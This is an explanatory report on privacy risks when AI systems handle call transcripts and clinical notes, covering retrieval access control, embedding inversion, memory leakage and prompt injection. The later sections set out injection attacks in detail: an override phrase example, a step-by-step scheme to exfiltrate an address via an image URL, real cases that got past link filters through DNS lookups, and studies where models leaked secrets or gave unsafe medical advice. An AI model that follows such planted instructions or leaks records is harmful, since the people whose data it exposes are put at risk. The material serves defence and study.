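| Prompting alone | In storage and any logs | Delete those copies | Summarising a call or drafting a note |
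| Retrieval | In storage, logs and a search index | Delete those copies, including the embeddings | Answering questions about past cases |
| Training | In the model's weights as well | Retrain the model | Learning a specialised pattern that instructions can't convey |

Retrieval is better than training for looking up facts. A search system can check whether an employee is allowed to see a record before returning it. A trained model has no such check on what it learned, so anyone who can query it may be able to extract any record it was trained on. Retrieval can also show which record an answer came from. However, it still gives the model private text and needs its own controls.

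Training can improve performance on specialised tasks. In Li and colleagues' study, a small model's first diagnosis was correct for 48.6% of patients without training and 54.8% with it. Because both figures are for the same small model, they don't show that training is better than giving a stronger model good instructions.

An organisation should therefore try prompting and retrieval first and measure what they can't do. If it still needs to train a model, it may not need real records. A bank that wants a model to match its tone, for example, can have employees write a few hundred replies to fictional customers. If the organisation does need real records, it can redact them, remove repeated passages and restrict the model to people who are already allowed to see all the records it was trained on.

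The risk also depends on the form of the output. If the bank trains a model to sort complaints and its software returns only one of 20 topic labels, nobody can make it write out Alder Street. Someone might still work out whether Helen's complaint was in the training data, but that would reveal much less about her than the address where she is staying.

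## Limiting what the model may retrieve, remember and repeat

Even if a bank keeps its call transcripts out of a model's training data, the model can still disclose them, because retrieval places passages from the transcripts in the model's context. Suppose a branch employee preparing a training session asks the bank's assistant what complaints customers have made involving Lakeside Gaming. The assistant answers that one customer suspects her husband, has left him and is staying with her sister on Alder Street. The employee asked a reasonable question, and nobody broke into the system or planted instructions in the records.

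### Why a model can't control access

The simplest precaution is to tell the model never to reveal a customer's address outside the disputes team. This makes the address less likely to appear in an answer but doesn't rule it out, because the model generates each word according to probabilities that depend on everything in its context. A database access rule, by contrast, checks the employee's identity against a list of permitted readers before any data leave the store, and it gives the same result every time.

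*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such an instruction helps. When GPT-5 wrote workplace messages from material it had retrieved, 27.8% of the messages disclosed something they shouldn't have. An instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced this to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of necessary details included from 93% to 81%. The bank's own software therefore has to decide what an employee may see, and must do so before the text enters the context.

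### From a question to an answer

Retrieval software splits transcripts into passages and finds those whose embeddings are closest to a question's. To control access, it also stores each passage with labels such as the customer number and the teams allowed to read it. After ranking the passages by closeness, it removes those the employee asking isn't allowed to read, and the model writes an answer from the closest remaining passages.

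The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding p, it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. It measures only similarity of meaning, so a passage from Helen's call can rank first for someone who has no right to read it.

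### Filtering before or after the search

The permission filter can also run before the search. Suppose an employee may read 5% of the bank's passages, and the search returns the ten closest. If the permitted passages are spread evenly, a filter that runs after the search leaves half a passage on average. About 60% of the time (0.95^10), it leaves nothing, even if the bank has many relevant passages the employee may read. If the filter runs first, the search returns the ten closest permitted passages.

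Filtering after retrieval also takes forbidden passages out of the store, so they may reach a debugging log or a second model that reorders the results. Even the number of removed results can be revealing. If an employee who knows Helen searches for "Okafor gambling" and the screen shows one hidden result, the employee can guess what it is.

Filtering first relies on a copy of the permissions in the search index, and that copy can be out of date. If an employee leaves the disputes team at noon and the index updates overnight, the employee can search dispute calls all afternoon. Filters can also make some fast search methods slower or less accurate. The safest arrangement is to filter by the labels in the index first, then check the remaining results against the live permission system before any of them reach the model. The second check adds little work because only a few results, perhaps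 ten, remain.

### How a passage loses its label

Suppose the bank restricts Helen's call to the disputes team and marks her new address as hidden from the other holder of her joint account. If the software doesn't carry these labels over to each copy, this is what can happen:

| Copy | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Full call | Everything | The disputes team |
| One passage | "I've moved out, I'm at my sister Ruth's on Alder Street" | Anyone who can search the index |
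| The next passage | "so please don't post anything to the house and don't tell him where I am" | Anyone who can search the index |
| Summary in the joint account's file | The disputed amount and the customer's new address | Both account holders |
| Monthly report on gambling complaints | A customer who left her husband and lives on Alder Street | Every branch manager |

The split has also separated the address from Helen's request to keep it secret. A model that receives only the passage with the address has no sign that repeating the address is dangerous. Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap by a few sentences, which would keep the address and the request together here. The software should also link every passage to the original call's label instead of copying the label once, so that a later restriction applies to all the passages.

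Summaries are harder to label because they can draw on several records. A safe rule is that only people who may read every source may read the summary:

readers(summary) = readers(record 1) ∩ readers(record 2) ∩ …

This rule may prevent all the managers from reading a report based on 200 calls from different teams. Someone with access to all the calls then has to check that the report contains no personal details before releasing it to them.

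### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, so a bank might protect its index less carefully than its transcripts. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested how much of the original text someone could recover from a stolen embedding. It used an attack introduced by Morris and colleagues in 2023, in which one small model guesses the text and another improves the guess. The software embeds the guess, and the second model revises it using the difference between its embedding and the stolen one. This process can repeat up to five times.

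The attacker needs to be able to use the same embedding service, but doesn't need any of the bank's text. Elaasar and Lopes trained their models on 8.8 million passages from the web, then tried to recover 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. This table shows how often they recovered the whole text, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces:

| Text | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed | GTR-base, an older open model |
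|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related prompts were questions rather than clinical notes, and many may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…". Passages from a call are usually much longer and less predictable, so an attacker would probably recover fewer of them in full. But a partial recovery could still include a street name, and the researchers didn't measure how often names or numbers were recovered. A more patient attacker could also run more rounds of correction.

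Training both models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which a determined attacker could afford. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that needs even less access because it works without querying the embedding model the victim uses.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that one proposed defence, multiplying every embedding by a secret number, has no effect in practice. This changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by dividing the embedding by its length. Adding random noise can make the original text harder to recover, but too much noise makes searches less accurate. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and retention periods as the text they came from.

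### Separate stores for separate customers

A scribe company that serves hundreds of clinics could put all the clinics' notes in one index and filter every search by clinic. If a programming mistake left the filter off one search, that search would expose every clinic's patients. If each clinic has its own store and access key, the same mistake returns nothing from the other clinics.

*Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a security researcher found one part of the meeting recorder tl;dv's database without this separation between customers. Anyone with a free account could list 181,874 meetings organised by 84,312 users. The list didn't include transcripts, but it did include the codes for joining the calls, and about 1,000 meetings were in progress at any moment. The researcher used the codes to join two of them. The fault was still open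 in July 2026, six months after the company received a report of it. It didn't depend on a language model, but one company had a list of so many meetings because of the demand for automatic notes.

A bank's customer-facing chatbot needs the same separation between individual customers. The software should take the customer number from the login and search only that person's records. If the model supplies the number instead, a misheard digit could expose another customer's records.

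### When the reader has permission but the message is wrong

An access filter controls whether a person may read a record, but not whether a detail from it belongs in a particular message. Suppose a member of the disputes team, who may read all of Helen's call, asks the assistant to draft a letter to both holders of the joint account about the payment. The assistant includes Alder Street so that the holders can confirm their address. Daniel then learns from the letter where Helen is, even though the access filter worked correctly.

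The philosopher Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) explains the mistake. On this view, a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Describing a disclosure takes five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes from one to the other. Changing only one or two of these can make a proper disclosure improper:

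| Information | Sender and recipient | Condition | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's new address | Helen to the bank | In confidence, so that the bank can reach her | Proper |
| Helen's new address | Disputes team to the bank's post room | To send her a replacement card | Proper |
| Helen's new address | Disputes team to Daniel | In a letter about the joint account | Improper |
| Luis's diagnosis | Mr Reyes to his doctor | For his own care | Proper |
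| Luis's diagnosis | The clinic to Mr Reyes's employer | In a letter about his fitness to drive | Improper |

The theory is harder to apply when people disagree about the norms. Ruth might object to the bank storing her street at all, while Helen needs the bank to have it. An access list is cruder, but the bank can check whether its software follows the list.

### How well models judge what belongs in a message

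*CI-Work* tests this judgement with 125 simulated office tasks. A model searches emails, chats and meeting transcripts, then writes a message to a manager, colleague or outsider. Most tasks have four details that the message needs and four that it shouldn't include. These are the results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Messages with at least one improper detail | Necessary details included |
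|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least but also left out nearly half of what recipients needed. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, larger versions included more necessary details and more improper ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes leave out a secret only because they fail to detect it in a long transcript.

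Improper disclosure also depends on how people use the assistant. Asking GPT-5 to be thorough increased it, and telling the model which sources to consult nearly doubled the rate. When the researchers raised the number of details of each kind from one to twelve, more messages contained improper details and the model left out more of what it needed. A bank can therefore improve both privacy and usefulness by retrieving fewer passages. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025. The scores also depend on another model's judgement, which matched human reviewers' in 83–91% of cases.

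Medical notes produce similar failures, and the results can change with the language. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, gave 13 models artificial notes with personal details and asked questions that could draw those details out indirectly. One question was about how to communicate with people in a support group, and a careless answer might include the patient's phone number. The researchers sorted 15 languages into three groups by how much training text is available. The table gives the share of answers that leaked personal information for five of the models:

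| Model | Widely available, such as English and Hindi | Less available, such as Bengali and Russian | Scarce, such as Swahili and Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 49.9% | 50.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model | 58.1% | 49.3% | 77.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 87.2% | 87.5% |

In Ghosh and colleagues' figures, LLaMA-3.2-3B leaked less than GPT-4o-mini in all three groups, although they describe GPT-4o-mini as the model with the lowest and most stable leakage. Leakage didn't follow a single pattern across languages, since GPT-4o-mini leaked most in the languages with the most training text and Qwen-2-1.5B leaked most in those with the least. The rates are high partly because the questions invited disclosure, but a clinic with Swahili-speaking patients still can't rely on a privacy test in English.

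### Assistants that remember

Assistants with persistent memory often put their saved notes about a user at the start of each new context, so a detail the user mentions while disputing a payment can appear months later in an email to their landlord.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten fictional people, each with an average of 147 personal details and 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. A model received all of a person's details and wrote a message for each task five times. GPT-5 had labelled each detail as necessary or improper for each task while playing three people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy, and the researchers used only the labels on which all three people agreed.

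The test counts a detail as a violation if the model reveals it at least once in a task where it doesn't belong. GPT-4o revealed 14.8% of the details improperly, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. GPT-4o's figure was again low partly because it shared less overall, including only 43.9% of the necessary details. The models usually identified the relevant area of a person's life but also shared details from that area that didn't belong in the task. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial details and 14.3% of the improper ones.

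These figures are cumulative, so they don't give the chance that a single message will leak something. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. If each unsuitable message independently has probability p of revealing a detail, the chance that at least one of n messages reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 55% when p = 2% and n = 40. A bank that tries each prompt once before launch could therefore miss most of the details that its assistant will eventually disclose.

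The dataset has weaknesses. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided it because many memories make sense only alongside others and much of the released data lacks labels. GPT-5 was also tested against labels it had supplied itself. But *CI-Work* found the same conflict between privacy and completeness with different tasks, so the problem probably isn't specific to this dataset. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness can make the problem worse. In one example, a model mentioned a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application. A clinic that fine-tunes an assistant should therefore repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

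### Memories that users can't see or delete

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) examined the memory of five commercial assistants in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. Two fictional users mentioned up to 83 kinds of personal detail in conversation, and the study compared what each assistant listed as saved with what it revealed when asked specific questions. ChatGPT listed 39.8% of the details, and the questions revealed another 31.3%. Gemini and Copilot listed none, but the questions revealed 30.1% and 34.9% respectively.

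The researchers then deleted everything they could and asked again. ChatGPT still revealed deleted details at an average rate of 17.8%, compared with 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. Some of these answers may have been guesses. The researchers chose unusual values to make guessing difficult, but a question about relationship status has few possible answers. Two users are also too few to rank the products reliably. Even so, a user can't safely conclude from an empty memory page that the assistant has forgotten everything.

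Shared accounts make this more dangerous. If Helen and Daniel use the same login for their joint account, a chatbot that remembers her conversation could offer him Alder Street as the delivery address for a new card. The bank should keep each person's memories separate and keep none for a shared login.

The bank can also store memories in its own database instead of using a provider's memory feature. Its software can then save only a few permitted items, such as a preferred language, show all of them to the customer and delete them when the case closes. The bank shouldn't let the model decide what to save. Jarin and colleagues found that when pasted text contained phrases such as "remember this", the share of details that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%.

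### Secrets that shape an answer without appearing in it

A model can refuse to reveal a secret and still give clues to it. Suppose an assistant has the number 47 in its context, with an instruction never to disclose it, and someone asks for a thousand random two-digit numbers. If the model chose evenly from all the others, each of them would almost certainly appear at least once, and the only missing number would be the secret.

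Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied this effect in eight commercial models. Real models don't choose numbers evenly, so the researchers first learned each model's habits. They gave it 1,000 secrets of their own, collected ten answers to each harmless request, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the answers. They then tested it on secrets it hadn't encountered. All eight models refused every direct request for the number, but the best results from harmless requests were much worse for privacy:

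| Length of secret | Model that leaked most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Recovered the full number every time |
| 4 digits | Claude Opus 4.6 | Recovered the full number 82% of the time |
| 8 digits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Recovered 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing measurable when the secret number had four or more digits. Across the eight models, those that avoided the number most strongly tended to leak the most. A more forceful instruction could therefore increase leakage. The attack on Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than chance with a short instruction, but recovered 64% of individual digits with a long, emphatic one.

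The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and which model holds it, and can send that model many requests. Requests for lists of numbers worked best, while open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. A reader of one ordinary email from the bank couldn't recover a card number this way.

Fairoze and colleagues also tried to infer whether particular memories, such as a health condition, were in the model's context when it wrote everyday messages. They tested one fictional person from *CIMemories*, with 15 memories. A judge that looked only for explicit disclosure detected 8.2% of the memories that were present, while the trained attacker detected 14.0% at the same false-alarm rate. The test was small and the improvement modest, but it shows that a filter that searches answers for forbidden words can miss some leaks.

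The practical remedy is to withhold from the model any secrets it doesn't need. If a bank requires callers to give a four-digit security code, its software can check the code against the stored one and give the model only the result.

### Notes that went to 65 people

An accurate summary can still go to the wrong people. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes an online meeting about liver patients that doctors at an Ontario hospital held on September 23, 2024. An AI note-taker called Otter.ai joined without notice, recorded the discussion, and afterwards emailed a summary and access to the transcript to a list of 65 people. The material included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

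The note-taking tool belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. The meeting's organiser had never removed him from the invitation, which was still in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, which the hospital had never approved, on his own device. It found the invitation and joined the meeting.

The hospital cancelled the note-taker's access and asked everyone to delete the email. Of the 65 people, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't confirm doing so. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital contact Otter.ai directly, delete the email from the departed staff's hospital accounts, and make hosts admit each participant from a virtual lobby.

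Even before AI note-takers, a former employee could have used an outdated invitation to listen in. The note-taker increased this risk because it could attend without anyone deciding to send it, and then give everyone on the invitation list a written record. The hospital later blocked the tool on its network, but that wouldn't have stopped this note-taker, which ran on an outsider's device.

### Review before sending

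The Ontario summary went out automatically. A person who had to approve the text and recipient list first might have noticed the former colleague's name. Review works less well when staff have to do it hundreds of times a day. If an assistant drafts 1,000 letters a month, 3% contain a detail that doesn't belong, and reviewers catch four out of five of these, six faulty letters still go out every month.

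Software can reduce the number of mistakes reviewers have to find. When the assistant drafts a letter, it can be limited to retrieving records that the writer and all the recipients are allowed to see. In a letter to Helen and Daniel, the assistant then can't mention Alder Street because it never receives the records that contain it. The software can also show the source of each sentence beside the draft and highlight any name, address or diagnosis that the recipient hasn't already received from the organisation.

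For a letter to Mr Reyes's employer about his fitness to drive, the clinic can go further and give the model only the doctor's conclusion and the dates it covers. The doctor then has two facts to check, and the model can't repeat Mr Reyes's diagnosis because it isn't in the context.

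## Instructions hidden in the records a model reads

The two facts in Mr Reyes's letter come from a doctor, so the clinic can trust them. But most of the text in conversational records comes from customers, patients and other outsiders, any of whom can write a sentence that changes what a model does. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats such text as an instruction, although its author had no right to instruct it.

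In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the model. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of someone who tells a hospital's assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and list every patient diagnosed with HIV. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in an email, web page or support ticket, and a model later reads it while doing a task for someone else. That person is the victim and may never see the instruction.

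### Why conversational records are exposed

Customers write the complaints a bank receives, and anyone can fill in its public contact form, even without an account. A hospital receives messages from patients and letters from other clinics. A model has to read this material to summarise it, so neither organisation can solve the problem of hidden instructions by keeping outsiders' text away from the model.

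An attacker can also hide the instruction from human readers. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes text written in characters that don't display on screen, and text almost the same colour as its background. Attackers may not need these tricks, because organisations often use models to process records that no employee has time to read.

A caller can also put an instruction into a phone transcript by saying it aloud, because speech recognition will write it down. If the transcript, like Helen's, has no speaker labels, nothing in it shows whether the caller or the employee said the sentence.

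The instruction also remains in the transcript after the conversation ends. Once a search index includes that transcript, the instruction enters a model's context whenever someone's question retrieves the passage, so one poisoned support chat could affect many employees over several months.

### How a model tells instructions from data

A model receives its instructions and the records in one sequence of tokens. Developers label each part by its source, such as the user, a tool, or the model's own earlier reasoning. A retrieved transcript normally has the tool label. Developers train the model to follow the user's requests and to treat tool results only as information.

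In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models rely on these labels. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Only the labels differed, so the classifier could learn only their effect.

They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Passages from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's. Changing the labels made almost no difference because the wording determined the score.

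The same confusion affects requests. In one model, text written like a user's message scored 99.7% as the user's under the user label and 87.6% under the tool label. A sentence in a support ticket that sounds like an employee's request can therefore have much the same effect as a real one.

This measure also predicted thefts. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, 2% succeeded in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. This correlation alone doesn't prove that wording causes the thefts, but a separate experiment also suggests that wording matters. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to harmful requests, and 61% of the attacks succeeded. When they rephrased the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

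### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work here

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a customer's surname straight into a command, an attacker can type SQL code in the surname box and the database will run it.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, then sends the surname separately. By then the database has fixed what the command does, so it treats anything in the blank as a surname, even if it looks like code. Using these queries everywhere prevents this kind of attack.

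A language model has no separate input for data. The labels around a transcript are tokens in the same sequence as the transcript, and the model learns from examples how much weight to give them. Brodt and colleagues point out that SQL injection and prompt injection have the same root cause, a failure to separate commands from data. However, SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can reach every tool and permission the application has. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that "prompt injection is not SQL injection", because people who accept the comparison may expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

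### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal data only if the system also has access to private data and some way to send it out. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". The card industry's council advises against giving all three to one system, as the banking rules above describe.

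Suppose Daniel wants to find Helen, and her bank has an assistant that can search every customer's records:

| Step | What happens | Condition it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel submits a complaint through the bank's public form, with a paragraph that reads like a case worker's request for Helen's current address | Untrusted text |
| 2 | A case worker asks the assistant to summarise the morning's complaints, which brings the paragraph into its context | Untrusted text |
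| 3 | The model treats the paragraph as the case worker's request and retrieves Helen's call | Private data |
| 4 | The model adds an image to its summary and puts "Alder Street" in the image's web address | A way out |
| 5 | The case worker's screen requests the image from Daniel's server, which records the address | A way out |

The case worker sees an ordinary summary, perhaps with a small broken image. Daniel never logs in to the bank, and the access log records only that an authorised employee's assistant opened Helen's record.

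The bank can stop this attack at several steps. If the assistant can open only the records of the customer who sent the complaint, step 3 fails. If the screen doesn't load external images, step 5 fails. Neither measure requires the model to recognise Daniel's paragraph as an attack.

### From Slack AI to Salesforce

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft in several widely used products:

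| Case | Where the instruction was | Private data within reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | A public channel in the company's workspace | Private channels | A link that the victim had to click |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | An email from outside | The victim's emails and files | An image that loaded by itself |
| ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | A public sales enquiry form | Customer records | A web domain that Salesforce still trusted after it had expired |
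| SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce, 2026 | A public sales enquiry form | Customer records | Lookups of web addresses |

The security company PromptArmor disclosed the Slack AI flaw in August 2024. The attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, which limited the danger, and the victim had to click a link. Slack fixed the flaw and reported no evidence that anyone had used it to access customers' data.

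EchoLeak had neither of those limits, since anyone could send the email and the victim didn't have to click. According to Zenity, a security company, the image's address began with a Microsoft domain that Copilot's protections trusted, so the victim's software requested the image automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, called it the first of its kind to need no click and warned that other companies' agents had the same weakness, according to The Hacker News (2025).

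The SalesBleed case most closely resembles the situation at Helen's bank. Salesforce's software stores companies' customer records, which its Agentforce agents work with. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that researchers at Zenity submitted an enquiry containing hidden instructions through a public form, and Salesforce saved it as a customer record. When an agent later processed the record, it followed the instructions and collected company names and deal sizes.

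A Salesforce safeguard removed untrusted links from answers, but the researchers got around it with the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find a website before they connect to it. The name a computer looks up can contain stolen data. Salesforce learned of the flaw in June 2026 and fixed it on August 18. The researchers had asked only for business details, but the agent's search tool could also have reached customers' contact records.

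Each repair closed one route without removing the underlying weakness. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed thefts through public forms in Agentforce three times, if one counts a flaw that Capsule Security reported in April. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes that flaw. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another flaw in Copilot, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made link. Microsoft fixed it in August 2026.

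Direct injection has also worked against customer service agents. In 2025, Zenity's researchers got an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to reveal complete customer records, although Microsoft says that particular attack no longer works (CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how the company's researchers got an AI travel agent to leak card details and book a trip for $0.

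### How often attacks succeed in tests

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured data theft by monitoring an agent's network traffic. They put a secret in the agent's context and asked it to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions. In 423 of 480 runs (88%), the agent sent data to the researchers' server. The summary looked normal in 95% of these runs, so a reviewer who read only the summaries would have missed nearly all the thefts. When given 120 harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

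The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. Ye and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for simple attacks. They asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. All but one of the newer models they tested uploaded the file in 0–2% of attempts, while gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. But when they added forged reasoning to the page, every model uploaded the file in 56–70% of attempts.

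Customer service models can also give in to customers who want something they aren't entitled to. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent 100 manipulative messages, spread over ten kinds of business, to five models. After adjustment for differences between businesses and between the two models that judged the replies, the success rates were:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
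| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

The success rate of attacks depended more on the type of business than on the model. Attacks on airline support succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with roughly 13–17% for the bank chatbot and 2–6% for the healthcare portal. The most effective technique was to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and ask the model to combine them. Zhang tested only the first reply, and the models had no tools or customer records, so these figures show how easily a customer can get a model to break its rules but provide little evidence about data theft.

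In healthcare, prompt injection can harm a patient even when no data is stolen. For *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues inserted hidden instructions and fake medical evidence into simulated consultations. Three small, older models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attempts. The researchers then tried to make GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts.

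Those 15 attempts covered one scenario, and the attack required malicious code in the patient's browser that could change messages before they reached the model. The instruction therefore arrived as part of the patient's message, and a model has more reason to follow an instruction there than in a retrieved document. Even so, a clinic that puts a chatbot on its website has to secure the web page as well as the model.

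### Why a 1% success rate can be enough

The formula for repeated disclosures, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent attacks succeeds, if each succeeds with probability p. At p = 1%, that chance is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300. At p = 0.1%, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. Software can submit that many messages to a public form in an afternoon, and the bank may see only a rise in odd complaints.

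Attempts aren't fully independent. The formula overstates the risk when an attacker resends a failed message, which will often fail again for the same reason, but understates it when the attacker sees the replies and can learn from them.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this second kind of attacker in April. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, in the instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model attacked it with ten messages per round, studied the replies and rewrote its most successful messages for the next round. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret, and stopped the main tests at 0.9:

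| Defence | Attacks before a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Filter on the user's messages, using patterns and a second model | About 390 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | About 490 |
| Marks around the user's text | About 840 |
| Instructions that rank the developer's text above the user's | About 2,470 |
| Rules before and after the other instructions | About 2,770 |
| Filter on the chatbot's answers | Never, in three runs of 5,000 |

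The scores stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A bank that tries 200 attacks before launch and sees no serious leak therefore has little evidence about what a patient attacker could do. However, these attacks were direct, and the attacker saw every reply. Daniel would get no feedback from a form unless one of his attempts worked.

Deep and colleagues turned off Gemini's own safety filters for the main tests. With the usual safeguards on but no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each revealed all three secrets within 100 attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 attacks to reach its highest score.

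### Ranked first, with few recorded incidents

Despite these demonstrations, reports of real thefts are rare. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published its 2026 list of the ten greatest risks in language model applications on August 4. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone (Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Incident data counted for only a quarter of the ranking, according to the security company ReversingLabs, so practitioners' votes mostly decided the order.

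OWASP says organisations work hard to stop these attacks, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data measure what has already caused harm.

Both explanations are plausible, but the low incident count can't confirm them, because it would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. Disclosure of sensitive information, which OWASP ranks second, doesn't have this gap between concern and evidence. Some injections may also be recorded as other kinds of incident, since a company that finds customer records on an outside server may never learn that a model sent them there after reading an instruction in a support ticket. The summaries in Lan and colleagues' test looked normal, which shows how easily a company could miss an injection.

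Thieves also have simpler methods. In the attack on Fireworks AI, they used stolen credentials instead of injection. Injection will become more rewarding as organisations give agents more tools. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its work requires, rose from sixth place to third in the same OWASP list.

The record of published incidents gives reason to doubt that an average bank is under constant attack, but it does little to justify leaving an agent unprotected. A bank can judge this risk better by looking at how easily outsiders can get text to the agent and what the agent can access than by counting published incidents. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's own resistance, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

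### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | None, although most simple attacks fail | Little for the bank, since the provider does the training |
| Input filter | Only that listed patterns don't get through | Honest messages that it blocks by mistake |
| Output filter | Listed secrets don't leave in their exact form | A complete list of secrets, and checks on every channel |
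| Fixed limits on tools and links | The agent can't reach records or sites outside the limits | Upkeep, and some useful tasks that the agent can no longer do |
| Separate reader and actor | The customer's words never reach a model with tools | More complex software, and less flexibility |
| Human approval | Certain actions don't happen without a person's consent | Staff time, and delays |

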